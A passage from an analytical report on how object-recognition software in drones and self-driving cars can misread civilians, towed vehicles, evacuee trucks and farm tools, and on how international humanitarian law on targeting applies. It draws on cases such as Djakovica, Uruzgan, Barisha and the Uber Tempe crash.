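"Tractor tows tank" and "tank tows tractor" are different claims, so a scene with n objects has n × (n − 1) ordered pairs to check: 2 for Denysenko's field and 90 for a road with ten vehicles. With 64 object classes, the number Saker gave for its drone, and ten relations, there are 64 × 64 × 10 = 40,960 possible triples, and nobody has training pictures for most of them. Engineers can avoid this problem by teaching the relation separately from the objects, so that a network learns "tows" from cars and trailers and then applies it to tractors and tanks. They can also use models that describe a scene in words.

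The link between the vehicles is also hard to see. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a steel cable 3 centimetres thick is less than a third of a pixel wide. The software would probably have to infer the tow from the vehicles' movement and temperature.

Movement can badly mislead a system that looks for active vehicles. The system gives low priority to a tank that has stood in a field for a month. When a civilian starts towing the tank with a tractor, it appears to be back in service, and the system raises its priority during the tow.

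Tracking software could correct the error if it were designed to compare the two vehicles' tracks. Suppose both vehicles travel at 18 kilometres an hour, or 5 metres a second. If they have separate drivers, and the second brakes equally hard but one second later, the gap between them shrinks by 5 metres. With a rigid tow bar, the gap hardly changes. A constant distance for ten minutes, through bends and stops, would be good evidence of a tow. The evidence is weaker with a cable, because the tank can roll forward when the tractor slows. Seven seconds of video may also be too short to show any braking.

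Heat can also help show whether a tank is being towed. A moving tank with a cold engine is probably on tow, because driving heats the engine and exhaust, while towing warms only the tracks and wheels. But sunshine also heats armour, and in a coarse thermal image the tractor's engine can merge with the tank's outline to form one warm, moving, tank-shaped object. A hot engine doesn't prove that soldiers are inside, either. The War Zone mentions a Russian mechanic's video, reposted three days into the invasion, that teaches civilians how to start an abandoned BTR armoured carrier.

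Even a system that correctly reported "tank, towed by tractor" might not be able to tell who had the tank. Armies tow their own broken tanks, and an enemy has good reason to attack one on its way to a workshop. The vehicle's type is weak evidence of who owns it, because Russia and Ukraine use many of the same types. The War Zone therefore saw a real risk that someone would mistake a vehicle in civilian hands for a Russian one. A Ukrainian flag on the tractor might not reassure a Ukrainian soldier either, since the army had warned that Russian troops might fly such flags to infiltrate Ukrainian areas.

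### Two failures on American roads

Self-driving cars also have to understand objects that belong together, and their failures leave much better records than those of weapons.

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck that faced backwards and sat at an angle, partly in a turning lane and partly in a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. The direction a vehicle faces is usually a good guide to where it will go, but this pickup was moving wherever the tow truck pulled it.

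The software misjudged the relation between the pickup and the truck towing it, as a drone might with a tank on tow. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that it failed to see the pickup or mistook it for something else. The scene was rare, since Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver by the time of the recall. But both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake within minutes, and a group of identical drones could do the same. Waymo began sending out a correction after nine days and finished about three weeks later. The recall covered as many as 444 vehicles, according to KRTV's *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck*. An army may learn of such an error much more slowly, because the people who could explain the scene may be dead, and a drone that explodes on its target cannot be examined like a dented car.

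The second case was fatal. On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had classes for vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, and a class called "other" for unknown objects. Investigators from the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructed its output from the car's own data:

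| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
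| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the label, so each change erased the record of her movement. When a label lasted long enough to provide a few positions, the software treated her as traffic travelling along the road. It detected that she was in the car's way only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in to avoid needless emergency stops. The car was doing 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

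The lost history mattered because the car had room to stop. It was nearly 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, and a calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that braking within Uber's own limits would have stopped it in a little over 40. The changing labels were one cause, but the NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

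A military tracker with the same flaw would lose its record of the tractor and tank moving together whenever the tractor's label changed, which might happen each time dust or trees hid part of it. The Tempe crash also shows that the usefulness of an "unknown" label depends on what the system does next. Uber's software applied that label several times and then treated the object as stationary.

### Is the tank still a military objective?

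The Government of Canada's *Chapter 4*, an official guide to the law on objects in war, confirms that even a military vehicle is a military objective only if attacking it offers a specific advantage. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein regrets that the definition in article 52(2) is so abstract and has no list of examples. A list would not help much here, because it would surely include tanks, and the doubt is about whether attacking this one would offer an advantage.

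The answer depends on who is attacking. Russia has a strong case for destroying the tank. Both sides may collect equipment that the other leaves behind, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022) explains, and it then belongs to the capturing state, not to the soldier who finds it. The state may also use it in battle. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025) gives the example of a Russian unit operating an American Bradley fighting vehicle captured from Ukraine. A Russian tank on its way to the Ukrainian army may therefore soon be a Ukrainian tank, and destroying it would prevent that.

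The case is weaker if the tank has no wiring or optics, or if the driver plans to sell it for scrap. Its parts may still be useful to an army, but the advantage has to be definite, not just possible. A working Tor-M2 is a much clearer target than Denysenko's carrier at the stamp launch.

Ukraine, by contrast, might have gained something by destroying the tank before the tow, if Russian troops could still come back for it, but it gains nothing by destroying the tank once a Ukrainian is pulling it towards Ukrainian lines. The same tank can thus be a military objective for a Russian drone and not for a Ukrainian one overhead at the same moment, even though software on both drones would correctly label it "T-80".

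### Is the driver taking part in hostilities?

A civilian driver loses protection only if the tow meets all three conditions in the ICRC's guidance on direct participation. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about each condition.

The first condition, the threshold of harm, can be met without violence. The ICRC's examples include denying the enemy the use of equipment. If Russian troops might have recovered the T-80 from Slatyne, towing it away meets this condition. The carrier at Mala Rogan is a harder case, because the Russians had already withdrawn and had probably lost the use of it for good.

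The second is direct causation, which the ICRC defines as harm "in one causal step". Taking a tank out of the enemy's reach may pass this test. Giving one's own army another tank probably does not, because it only builds the army's capacity to do harm later. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who drives an ammunition truck to an active firing position is almost certainly taking a direct part, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. Towing a tank to a repair yard resembles the trip to the port. The case for direct participation is stronger if the army asks for the tow as part of a particular operation.

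Airwars explains the third requirement, belligerent nexus, as the person's intention to help one side. The ICRC defines it by the objective purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind. Its experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably determine a civilian's motives during an operation. Like the thief who steals weapons for personal gain, the driver who wanted a tank for himself would keep his protection, at least until he handed the tank over.

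Farmers also have reasons of their own to move military hardware. Mykola Dubyna's tractor hit an anti-tank mine in March 2023 on the way to clear rocket remains from a field before sowing, according to UNITED24's *Mykola Dubyna* (2024). The ICRC counts clearing the enemy's mines as military harm, so without the third condition, the requirement of a nexus, a farmer like the one at Hrakove who cleared mines only to plant grain could come close to losing protection.

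Under these conditions, Kychuk's tow comes closest to direct participation. It took place under fire, possibly within the enemy's reach, and the clip went straight to a military official. But the tank was stuck and the Russians may already have abandoned it, which weakens the case for direct participation. Denysenko's tow is much further from meeting the conditions.

Others might disagree about which acts count as direct participation. In *Civilian Non-violent Defence against Russian Warfare*, Millmann and Hüsch (2024) apply the conditions to many acts by Ukrainian civilians, though not to tows. They conclude that making Molotov cocktails is not direct participation, whereas Airwars thinks it probably is. At one point they write that only violent acts can meet the threshold, which would exclude every tractor driver, but elsewhere they accept that non-violent sabotage can meet it too. They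 also doubt that a soldier who had to decide quickly would work through all three conditions.

### What follows for the driver

The questions about the tank and the driver are separate, which gives four combinations:

| | Driver not taking a direct part | Driver taking a direct part |
|---|---|---|
| **Tank is a military objective** | The attacker may strike the tank, but must count the driver as a civilian | The attacker may strike both |
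| **Tank is not a military objective** | The attacker may strike neither | The attacker may target the driver during the tow, but not the tank |

A soldier at the wheel would be a lawful target during the tow and afterwards.

The top left case is probably the most common if the attacker is Russian. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The ICRC applies this rule to the driver on the road to the port. The ammunition truck is a lawful target, but an attacker has to take the driver's probable death into account. One death might not be excessive for destroying a working Tor-M2, which can shoot down aircraft, but it is much harder to justify for a carrier with no wiring. The attacker also has to consider anyone riding on the tank or running behind it, unless they are taking a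 direct part in hostilities.

The tractor's status is separate from the tank's. While it pulls a tank for the army, it may become a military objective through its use. If there is doubt, the presumption in article 52(3) applies to the tractor but not to the tank.

If the software reports only "tank", the attacker cannot weigh the harm to the tractor driver, who is sitting a few metres from the point of impact. Better recognition would help an attacker who wants to obey the law, but it would not protect civilians from deliberate attacks. *Russian Drone Operators Conduct “Safari” on Ukrainian Farmers, Intercepted Footage Shows* (Kohanets, 2025) reports a Ukrainian brigade's claim that Russian drone operators deliberately chased farm workers.

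An attacker who wants to obey the law but has only the video will rarely know who is driving. The attacker must treat the driver as a civilian if in doubt, and must also take feasible precautions. Waiting is often an easy one, because the tank cannot move without the tractor. A drone with enough battery can wait until the driver has unhitched the tank and left.

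## Evacuees in army trucks and refugees in convoys

A tractor pulling a tank at least looks unusual from the air, but an army truck full of evacuees can look the same as one full of soldiers, and the label "truck" is correct for both. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, the journalist Katrina Manson described an early commercial demonstration of object-recognition software, in which labels like "motorbike", "vehicle" and "basket" appeared over a film scene of James Bond riding through a market. The labels identified the objects, but not who owned them or what they were being used for.

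News reports show that civilians often ride in military vehicles. The evidence on how observers misread vehicles comes from three air attacks, all under human control. A recognition system was reportedly involved in only one, at Barisha, Syria, in 2019.

### Army trucks at Mosul and Kherson

In March 2017, while Iraqi forces fought Islamic State for the western half of Mosul, Bilal Abduljabbar climbed onto the back of an Iraqi army truck with two teenage children. Naharnet's *Escaping IS-Held Mosul, Residents Head into Unknown* describes a crowd at a bus station on the edge of the city pushing for places on buses and army trucks, and one truck pulling away with dozens of people crammed into the back. In UN News' *Civilians who fled Mosul still vulnerable, need assistance*, the UN's humanitarian coordinator said Iraqi forces evacuated a million civilians during the nine-month battle. Nobody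 seems to have counted how many of them travelled in army trucks.

The Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine burst on 6 June 2023 and flooded parts of Kherson, within range of Russian guns. In *Citizens embark on chaotic scramble to escape floodwaters after Ukraine dam breach*, Chernov (2023) describes seeing dozens of people on a river island climb onto the tops of military trucks. One truck stalled in the water, and an attempt to tow two rafts behind another failed when the ropes snapped. Ukrainska Pravda's *We are not afraid, we have sailed home* (2023) reports that more than 2,000 people left Kherson in two days, about 1,500 of them from the island. The State Emergency Service also used amphibious all-terrain vehicles. The service reports in Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s Emergency Service shows equipment damaged by invaders during flood evacuation* that Russian shelling damaged a Bohun off-road truck,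 a medical van and a rescue vehicle. The report does not establish what the gunners thought they were firing at.

Passengers in an open truck are visible from above, but a canvas cover hides them. A thermal camera is little help then, because it mostly measures the temperature of the canvas. Even when passengers are visible, a detector might report "truck" and "twelve persons" for both a Kherson family with its neighbours and an infantry squad, since soldiers also ride on top of vehicles. A human viewer might notice children, suitcases or a German shepherd. Software would need a sharp enough image and training on such details to notice them.

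The direction of travel is a weak clue to whether a truck is carrying civilians. Trucks leaving a battle can carry evacuees, wounded soldiers or units going to rest, and a truck that takes civilians out may bring ammunition back the same day.

The truck is still a military objective, but destroying it is much harder to justify with dozens of civilians in the back than with only a driver. An attacker who sees only the word "truck" can't tell which case it is.

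### Ground robots near the front

In some Ukrainian front-line towns, civilians are evacuated on the remote-controlled ground robots that the army uses to take food and ammunition to its troops and bring back the wounded. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how the 3rd Army Corps used one to evacuate Antonina Horuzha, a 77-year-old woman who was struggling to get out of Lyman. The operators had attached a scrap of blanket with the message "grandma, sit down", and she rode out on top of the robot. In September, the K-2 brigade sent a robot that usually hauls ammunition to fetch civilians whom a Russian drone had wounded in their house. Soldiers walked the whole route with it, according to *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people* (Mukhina, 2026).

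Such rides are presumably a tiny share of the robots' work. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots carried out 31,398 missions in October 2026 alone. An enemy who treats every one of them as military will nearly always be right about the machine, and Horuzha's ride would barely affect the result of a recognition accuracy test. The same article describes two local people on bicycles who stopped to pull a stuck combat robot out of the mud with a rope, which raises the same legal questions as towing a tank.

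*Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russian drones and artillery already fire on robots carrying wounded troops. The law forbids attacks on civilians and on wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting, so a person lying on a cargo robot is probably protected from attack, whichever side they belong to. The robot is still a military objective, and soldiers might exploit a rule that spared every robot with a passenger. But software could apply such a rule just by detecting a person on the robot, which is much easier than telling civilians from soldiers.

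Many evacuations still use ordinary vehicles with crews. On 10 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a police team in Druzhkivka, in the Donetsk region, while it was evacuating a man with reduced mobility. RBC-Ukraine reported that five people were hurt, and Regionews reported that the police got the civilians out despite their own shrapnel wounds. The drone was an FPV, which a pilot normally steers by live video, so the attack is not evidence of a software error.

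### Drone jammers on volunteers' vehicles

Volunteers who evacuate civilians are at risk from drones, and some want to fit their vehicles with jammers, which block the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The armed forces also use jammers. *Can volunteers use electronic warfare equipment?*, a legal analysis by Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian organisation that documents war crimes, responds to claims in the Ukrainian media that using a jammer makes a volunteer a legitimate target.

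Truth Hounds applies the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation in hostilities. A volunteer who jams Russian drones so that Ukrainian armour can advance meets all three, but in its view one who jams them to protect evacuees does not, because the purpose is self-defence rather than helping one side against the other. It adds that a jammer on a van also disrupts nearby Ukrainian drones, so it would be a poor way to support the Ukrainian army.

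The argument is persuasive for a lone van on an evacuation run, but weaker for a van that drives close to military vehicles. The ICRC accepts force in self-defence against unlawful violence, but a drone attack on a tank is not unlawful violence. If a volunteer's jammer brings down a drone heading for a tank, it has protected the tank, even if the volunteer didn't intend that. The drone's pilot sees the same van and loses the same signal in both cases. A pilot in doubt must presume that both the volunteer and the van are civilian.

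A trained classifier might instead treat a jammer as evidence that a vehicle is military. Most vehicles with jammers in an army's drone footage are probably military, so a network could learn to rely on the box and antennas on the roof, much as networks trained on MSTAR learned to use the ground around each tank to identify it. A weapon could also home in on the jammer's signal.

Near Pokrovsk in February 2025, a volunteer evacuation team left its jammers behind so that nobody would mistake its vehicles for military ones. A Russian drone still struck its minibus, which was marked "EVACUATION" in red letters on white, and the driver lost an arm and a leg. Truth Hounds lists several more attacks on volunteers in 2025 and treats them as deliberate. A UN commission also concluded that drone attacks in the Kherson region were deliberate. Pilots there could see on live video that their targets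 were civilians, so looking more civilian would not have helped.

The military experts Truth Hounds consulted advise civilians against jammers, partly because drone frequencies keep changing, and recommend drone detectors instead. A jammer also would not stop drones that have no link to a pilot, like the Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia, but it would still make the van look military.

### Soldiers in civilian vehicles

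Armies also use civilian vehicles. In Ukraine, troops on both sides drive ordinary cars, pickups and vans, and Russian assault groups have attacked on motorcycles. *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a more unusual case, the rescue of a wounded Ukrainian soldier near Dobropillia. National Guard troops used a monowheel, a single-wheeled electric scooter, before a robot carried him 14 kilometres to safer ground. Soldiers can also hide among civilians on foot. In IBTimes UK's *Thousands flee western Mosul as Iraqi forces battle Isis fighters*, a senior Iraqi officer said that some Islamic State fighters got close to elite units in Mosul by mixing with displaced people.

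An army whose recognition software ignores vans will miss real targets, so its engineers have a reason to add "van", "pickup" and "motorcycle" to the classes the software recognizes. The Pentagon has not published Maven's class list, so outsiders cannot check how far it has done this. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, mentions only that operators in Somalia found the early models useful for detecting "people and vehicles".

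Adding these classes stops the software from mislabelling a van as an armoured carrier, but the correct label doesn't show whether the van belongs to the army. If one van in twenty on a road does, a weapon that attacks everything it correctly identifies as a van will hit 19 civilian vans for every military one.

Engineers could try to train a model to recognize military vans as a separate class, using cues such as camouflage nets, mud, jammers and anti-drone cages. But civilians near the front also drive through mud and face drones, and these cues become less reliable as civilians adopt more of the army's protective equipment.

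Civilian classes can also protect people if the software uses them as a reason to hold fire, but this too requires someone to include tractors and buses in the list of classes. NATO adopted a similar rule in 1999, after its pilots bombed a column of refugees.

### The convoy at Djakovica

The attack near Djakovica on 14 April 1999 is the best documented case of aircrew mistaking a refugee convoy for a military one. The ICTY committee that reviewed it still found the exact facts hard to establish, including how many aircraft took part and whether they hit one convoy or two. It assumed there were two convoys, both containing civilian vehicles. According to the Yugoslav government, more than a thousand people, mostly women, children and the elderly, were travelling in cars and on tractors and carts.

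The committee pieced together this sequence, in which most of the times are approximate:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | An F-16 pilot sees a line of burning villages and, near the newest fire, three dark green vehicles of the same shape that look like troop carriers |
| 11:10 | The F-16 bombs the first vehicle; the pilot passes on the coordinates and leaves to refuel |
| 11:35 | A second F-16 arrives and its pilot sees large vehicles near a group of buildings |
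| 11:48 | One laser-guided bomb falls there |
| 12:16 | The crew of a third aircraft "verifies" a large convoy south-east of Djakovica as Yugoslav army |
| 12:19 | That aircraft bombs the convoy, and destroys another vehicle over the next 15 minutes or so |
| 12:35 to 12:45 | The first F-16, now back, drops three more bombs |
| 12:40 | Someone raises a doubt, because Serb forces do not usually travel in convoys of that size |
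| 13:00 | An order suspends the attacks until someone can verify the target |

Two Jaguar aircraft also dropped a bomb each and missed. Between 70 and 75 people died and about 100 were injured.

NATO first denied responsibility, then blamed the pilots' naked-eye view from high altitude. A rough calculation shows why the pilots could see so little detail. A person with normal sight can distinguish points about a sixtieth of a degree apart, which is about 1.3 metres on the ground from 15,000 feet (4.6 kilometres). A four-metre tractor therefore covers only about three distinguishable points.

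A trained classifier would use some of the cues that misled the pilots. It learns size and shape from pictures, and colour if it has a colour camera. Tracking software can also measure spacing and speed, which a single image doesn't show. The vehicles did look like tractors in the cockpit video. Software working from that video would have had a better view than the pilots, but it would have benefited only if "tractor" was one of its categories.

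Someone finally doubted the target because the convoy was too long for a Serb unit. A detector that labels each vehicle separately would probably have missed that too, because it doesn't assess the convoy as a whole. Engineers could write a rule for convoy length if they thought of it beforehand.

Passing coordinates from one crew to the next can also spread a mistake. The second pilot arrived expecting to find Serb forces, and the third crew went from verification to bombing in three minutes. Drones that share a map of labelled targets could pass on a wrong label in the same way, but more quickly.

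Some of the vehicles in the convoy may have been military. NATO always maintained that Serb military vehicles were escorting it. *Convoy of the Damned* reports what survivors and people who lived nearby told the journalist Robert Fisk when he went back to the road seven months later. A 16-year-old recalls an army lorry and a truck with a mounted gun among the tractors. The daughter of a tractor driver who died in the bombing says that Serbs in troop transporters drove up and down the column, ordering people to go faster and then slower. If these accounts are right, the escort caused some of the speed and spacing that the pilots took for signs of a military column. The pilots would then have correctly identified some of the vehicles as military but wrongly assumed that the rest were too.

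Fisk's witnesses also describe soldiers using civilian vehicles. A farmer told him that one of the trucks NATO hit was a bread lorry in which a soldier was delivering cigarettes to army bases. NATO had received reports that Serb forces were using civilian vehicles, so a pilot who believed the reports could see a tractor and still consider it a target.

The committee concluded that NATO had not attacked civilians deliberately. It thought the aircrews could have benefited from flying lower early on to look more closely, but it found nothing unlawful in staying above the range of air defences. It also noted that most of the aircraft were F-16s, in which one person had to both fly and identify the target. The committee judged that neither the crews nor their commanders had been reckless enough for criminal charges, and it recommended that the prosecutor not open an investigation. This finding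 concerned criminal guilt and left open whether NATO took enough care.

The committee wrote that the attack stopped as soon as the crews became aware of civilians, but in its own timeline about 20 minutes passed between the first recorded doubt and the order to end it. During that time the people on the scene believed they were looking at a mixture of military and civilian vehicles. NATO later changed its rules so that pilots were not to attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones. Human Rights Watch, which the committee quotes, concluded from this change that NATO knew its precautions had been insufficient.

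### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

A similar mistake happened in Afghanistan, despite better cameras and more time. Soon after midnight on 21 February 2010, two SUVs and a pickup set out from a group of mountain villages for the main road to Kandahar and Kabul. Cockburn, in *Kill Chain*, describes more than thirty men, women and children crammed inside, four of them under six years old. A few miles away, in Uruzgan province, American special forces were searching a village for insurgents, and intercepted messages suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them.

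The crew of a Predator drone, working from Nevada, followed the vehicles for three and a half hours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the ground commander could not see the vehicles and relied on what the crew reported. The crew led him to believe that everyone on board was an armed insurgent, even though observers had spotted two children near the vehicles. A Kiowa helicopter then fired missiles and rockets at the convoy, and stopped when its own crew noticed brightly coloured clothing, a sign of women and children. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The Los Angeles Times (2011) put the dead at 15 or more.

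As far as the published accounts show, everyone identified the vehicle types correctly, but the crew misinterpreted what the people did. At 5:41 a.m., the pilot thought the passengers had thrown someone into the back of the pickup, while the sensor operator thought two men were wrestling there. The pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without asking the analysts watching the same video, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. When the convoy halted just before sunrise, a pilot reported 18 passengers "dismounted and spreading out", as The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* recounts. The ground commander believed the vehicles were carrying out a flanking manoeuvre.

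Holder (2022) argues in *Compliance Trap* that the legal checks contributed to the error. To justify an attack, the crews and commanders needed to find "military aged males" and hostile intent. They became good at describing the scene in those terms and then failed to look at it in any other way. Software that labelled the passengers "adult male" would have made the same checklist easier to complete. Software that reported "child" each time it detected one might have helped, because the count of children would have stayed on the screen after people had dismissed it. But the drone crew could have ignored those labels too, since the investigation found that it ignored or played down evidence that the convoy was not an attacking force.

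The case also shows that waiting is a useful precaution only if the observers are willing to change their minds. The investigators praised the ground commander for letting the situation develop for several hours, but said that the drone crew's inaccurate reports and the command posts' poor analysis had wasted the time. The commander of NATO forces, General Stanley McChrystal, formally reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

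### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the house in Barisha, in north-west Syria, where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm labourer, had been working at an olive press and was on his way home in a van with two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. An American helicopter fired on the van. The three men got out and the helicopter fired again, killing the cousins and blowing off Barakat's right hand.

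*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed while most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the house. The ground commander then called in the attack. A second version of the article, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), cites Manson's book for Maven's role, so the claim rests on one journalist's reporting, though Manson interviewed hundreds of people for the book.

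NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) draws on a redacted copy of the Pentagon's own file on the attack, and does not mention Maven. At 11:26 pm the van turned onto the road to Baghdadi's house, with American troops about 344 metres ahead. They watched it drive 165 metres and did nothing to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. At that speed, the troops would have had about 25 seconds to warn the driver earlier, while the van drove the 165 metres.

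If Manson's account is right, Maven did what its designers wanted by finding a vehicle that people had overlooked. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, but this one was correct. The same ability had been useful in another raid, when an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. But a commander learns from a detection only that a vehicle is there. In the middle of a raid, with soldiers a few hundred metres down the road, a vehicle that appears without warning looks like a threat, and there is little time to find out more. It is not clear that the men would have been safer without Maven, since the van was already driving towards the troops, who might have noticed it later and been more alarmed.

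The US military rejected Barakat's claim. In NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020), a spokesman for Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that the van had accelerated towards the helicopter after the warning shots. He said the men had then run towards Baghdadi's house without raising their hands, which the troops took as hostile intent. The military classified all three as "enemy combatants", although they had not opened fire and it had no evidence of weapons. Dana Pittard, a retired American general, thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves but also found the driver's reaction natural, since someone who sees a shot in the dark may speed up and keep driving.

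The file weakens the official account further. A pilot took an explosion after the first strike as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the investigators could not determine what caused the explosion. They apparently never spoke to Barakat. The analyst who summarised the case recommended a top-secret annex with intelligence on who the men were, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it. Barakat's representatives have receipts showing that he was taking olives to the press in the days before the attack. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, calls the case a misidentification.

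In 2024 Central Command told NPR that it was close to finishing a second review to determine conclusively whether the men were civilians. According to Shabibi, it never released the results.

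## Hunting rifles, farm tools and cameras in civilian hands

The American military had no evidence that the men in the van at Barisha carried weapons. In other attacks, soldiers fired because they thought they saw a weapon in someone's hands. Sometimes the object was a tool or a camera, which is a labelling error, as with the tractors at Djakovica. It can also be a real rifle that belongs to a hunter, a shepherd or a guard. Soldiers then identify the object correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it, as with a tank on tow.

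No published test shows how well a military recognition system can tell a rifle from a spade. The evidence on misidentified objects comes from attacks by human crews and soldiers, laboratory experiments on people, and gun detectors in American schools.

### A rifle twenty pixels long

A frame of 4K video is 3,840 pixels wide. If a drone films a strip of ground 190 metres wide, each pixel covers about 5 centimetres. From above, a metre-long hunting rifle is then about 20 pixels long and about one pixel wide, and so is the handle of a spade. The blade, at about four pixels by five, would distinguish the spade from a rifle, but not while it is in the soil. A Kalashnikov's curved magazine sticks out by about four pixels when seen from the side, but many hunting rifles have no such magazine.

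Engineers use the Johnson criteria as a rule of thumb for how much detail a viewer needs. In the late 1950s John Johnson, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, had observers look at military targets through image intensifiers, which brighten night scenes. He measured detail in line pairs. A line pair is one dark bar and one bright bar, so an image needs at least two pixels to show one. Observers needed about 1 line pair across a target's smallest dimension to detect that something was there, 4 to recognise what kind of thing it was, such as a tank or a truck, and 6.4 to identify the exact type. Leachtenauer explains that observers succeed half the time at these levels of detail.

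Johnson's original measure is too pessimistic for long, thin objects, whose length helps people to see them. At one pixel wide, the rifle gets only half a line pair, so by that measure most observers would not even detect it. Laser Focus World's *Surveillance cameras steal away the night* describes a common alternative, which takes the square root of the target's area as its size. For an object of 1 metre by 5 centimetres, such as the rifle or the spade handle, that is about 22 centimetres, or 2.2 line pairs.

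*Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* (Adomeit, 2012) derives criteria specifically for things that people hold. Seventeen observers viewed infrared images with no time limit and chose among 13 possible answers. The resulting standard target is 24 centimetres and one degree warmer or cooler than its background. It takes 2.5 line pairs to detect, 3.5 to recognise and 5 to identify. At 5 centimetres per pixel, the target spans 4.8 pixels, or 2.4 line pairs, just short of what detection requires.

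Leachtenauer also gives a formula for other levels of success. If N is the number of line pairs on the target and N50 the number needed for success half the time, then

P = (N/N50)^k / (1 + (N/N50)^k), where k = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N50)

With Adomeit's criteria, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Ground covered by one pixel | Detect | Recognise | Identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 47% | 23% | 10% |
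| 2.5 cm | 93% | 76% | 47% |
| 1 cm | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |

The 10 per cent is little better than chance, since guessing among 13 answers would be right about 8 per cent of the time. The observers also knew that the object was one of 13, an advantage soldiers lack. Like a closed-set classifier, they never had to deal with an object outside the list. Adomeit calls the values preliminary and wants further tests with other viewing angles, other ways of carrying the object, and movement.

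Moyer, Hixson and colleagues (2006), in *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects*, also tested people on thermal images, which they shrank to simulate distance. Software is not subject to the limits of human eyesight. It can combine several video frames and may pick up faint patterns that a person would overlook, but it cannot recover detail that the sensor never captured. If a rifle and a spade handle look the same in the image, a network that must choose between them will rely on whatever else it has learned to associate with rifles, such as posture, clothing or location.

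A drone can get more pixels on the object by flying lower. With the same lens, halving the height gives 2.5 centimetres per pixel instead of 5, but the camera covers only a quarter as much ground. The people below are also more likely to hear the drone, and to shoot at it if they are soldiers.

### Sickles, cameras and a child

On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province, Afghanistan, saw four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. The enemy had attacked the post every day for a week and had once used a position near that spot. One person seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. None wore the headscarf that women there traditionally wear, so the soldiers took them for men, and the commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four other young people. The victims were aged 6 to 17. They had been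 cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and were using their headscarves to carry it.

CNA (2018), an American research organisation that works for the Navy, uses the case to argue that leaving the decision to fire to a human does not rule out error. A recognition system might have helped if it had correctly labelled a sickle or a child. But a sickle is smaller than a rifle, and a detector trained on adults and weapons might have reinforced the soldiers' mistake. A network that had learned to recognise women by their headscarves would also have made the same mistake as the soldiers when the headscarves were missing.

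CNA also describes a case from 12 February 2010 in which American snipers, shortly after a gunfight, saw a man in a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. He climbed out, still holding it, and they killed him. Afghan police who were with the snipers then recognised him as a local farmer. The snipers had magnifying scopes, so they probably saw much more detail than a drone would at 5 centimetres per pixel, but they lacked the police's personal knowledge of the man, which no camera provides.

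Watching for longer does not always help either. The American-led coalition observed a building in Raqqa, Syria, for six hours before striking it on 7 December 2016. Airwars (2023), drawing on the Pentagon's declassified assessments of civilian harm, reports that the coalition wrongly judged the people there to be carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests. The strike killed at least seven civilians. Longer video may add little information about an object if every view comes from the same angle and distance.

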